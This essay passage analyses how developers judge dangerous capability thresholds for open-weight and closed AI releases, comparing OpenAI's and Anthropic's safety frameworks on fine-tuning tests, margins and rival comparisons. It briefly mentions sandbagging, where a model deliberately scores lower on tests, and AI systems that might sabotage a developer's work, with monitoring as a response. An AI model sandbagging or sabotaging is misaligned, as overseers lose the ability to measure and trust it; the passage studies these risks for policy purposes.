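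When open models lag far behind closed ones, their much lower scores make them look unimportant. The lag also gives governments and companies more time to prepare before the same capabilities are freely available. Publishing stronger weights shortens that time, even if a more capable closed model has existed for months.

### Small additions that cross a threshold

A release can add little to the capability already available and still cross a threshold. In the example with a threshold of 60, the new model could reach 65 after fine-tuning and the best rival only 58. The release adds just 7 points, but that raises openly available capability above the threshold.

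The same thing can happen gradually. Suppose the best fine-tuned open model scores 42, and reviewers approve any release that adds less than 5 points to what is already available. Five developers then publish models in turn, each adding 4 points. Every developer truthfully reports a small increase and follows the rule, but because the baseline rises with each release, the fifth model scores 62.

Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because otherwise a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical without any clear jump. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. They suggest working on ways to stop people from tuning models for certain tasks, and on making society more resilient to the threats.

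One way to stop the baseline from rising is to fix it at a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biology and chemistry by comparing the help a model rated High gives a novice with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is similar. It covers models that could replace scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

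Under definitions like these, a newer generalist can't make an older model less dangerous. If fine-tuning takes the older model past the threshold, it stays past it even when better models appear. Being overtaken may still be relevant to what the developer should do about the older model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both deal with capability thresholds, but they give different amounts of detail about testing. The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) with the thresholds and recommendations in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (effective July 2026).

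| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Must testers fine-tune the model? | They should if OpenAI will release the weights | The thresholds come with no set test method |
| How large a margin? | No figure, but testers treat each result as a lower bound | No figure, but developers should make a strong argument |
| Can other developers' models affect the decision? | Yes, they can justify weaker safeguards under strict conditions | Yes, Anthropic aims to reduce risk across the whole industry and won't commit to the full recommendations alone |

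OpenAI wants its tests to approximate everything a likely attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that hardly ever refuses. Under the framework, they are also supposed to match the attacker's expected access, for example by fine-tuning models whose weights OpenAI will release.

According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler welcomed version 2 overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. In the earlier beta version, OpenAI had noted that fine-tuning for a particular field might bring out more of a model's capabilities.

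The new wording makes sense if outsiders can't change a closed model's weights. If OpenAI later enables fine-tuning or releases the weights, its framework can lead to a new assessment of an existing model when the earlier reports no longer apply. Adler's criticism is strongest in the case of theft, which, unlike a release, OpenAI doesn't plan. An attacker who steals a closed model's weights can fine-tune it as freely as an open one, and if OpenAI has tested only the original, it won't know how much the theft has increased the risk.

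Anthropic pays more explicit attention to theft. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument covering both ordinary use and stolen weights. For novel weapons, it also mentions modified weights. A developer would struggle to make that argument well without some idea of what fine-tuning would add. However, Anthropic doesn't prescribe the tests, and writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold.

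OpenAI comes close to the right principle on margins but does not quantify it. It treats any single attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, says it takes this uncertainty into account, and plans to reassess models as techniques improve. It is more definite about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could. In that case, it proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true performance. The same approach would suit fine-tuning, where testers also know that the measured score may be too low.

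OpenAI writes in a footnote to the framework that a model it fine-tunes from one that was below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This is a sensible default for a company that makes many small updates to models far below the threshold, but a poor one for a model just below the threshold. If the original model scores 58 and the threshold is 60, a gain of 3 points looks insignificant but puts the new model above the threshold. Whether an increase is significant should depend on how much of the gap to the threshold it could close.

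OpenAI also allows comparisons with other developers' models, but mainly when deciding on safeguards for a model that has already reached High or Critical. If another company releases a system at that level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

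These conditions address part of the problem of a rising baseline. If each company had to stay more protective than the least careful one, standards could still fall gradually, but every step would be public and would need a separate judgment about overall risk. That judgment matters most, because a change may look harmless compared with the latest release but not with the situation two years earlier.

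Anthropic has gone further towards judging its risks by what other developers do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its original policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic now argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that the world could become less safe if careful companies paused while others continued without strong protections. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

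This reasoning is partly sound, because one company's restraint may achieve little if a rival offers the same capability without safeguards. But if every company treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed, each can correctly say that stopping would change little, and the total risk will keep rising. Anthropic tries to avoid this with commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting the same standard. Until then, its comparison with the rest of the industry gives it a reason to continue despite a risk, but doesn't show that its models lack dangerous capabilities.

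Anthropic still allows inability arguments in one area, where a company relies heavily on AI systems that might conceivably sabotage its work. It expects the first safety arguments there to depend largely on the limits of what the systems can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, access restrictions and evidence about how the systems tend to behave.

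OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and published a separate document relating its practices to California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. By August, the company had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework because of evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that the company now uses safety cases, and describes protections that include isolating models from the internet during training and monitoring them when they use tools.

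A developer can use such protections only while it controls the computers running the model. An untested assumption about fine-tuning is therefore more dangerous for an open-weight release than for a closed one.
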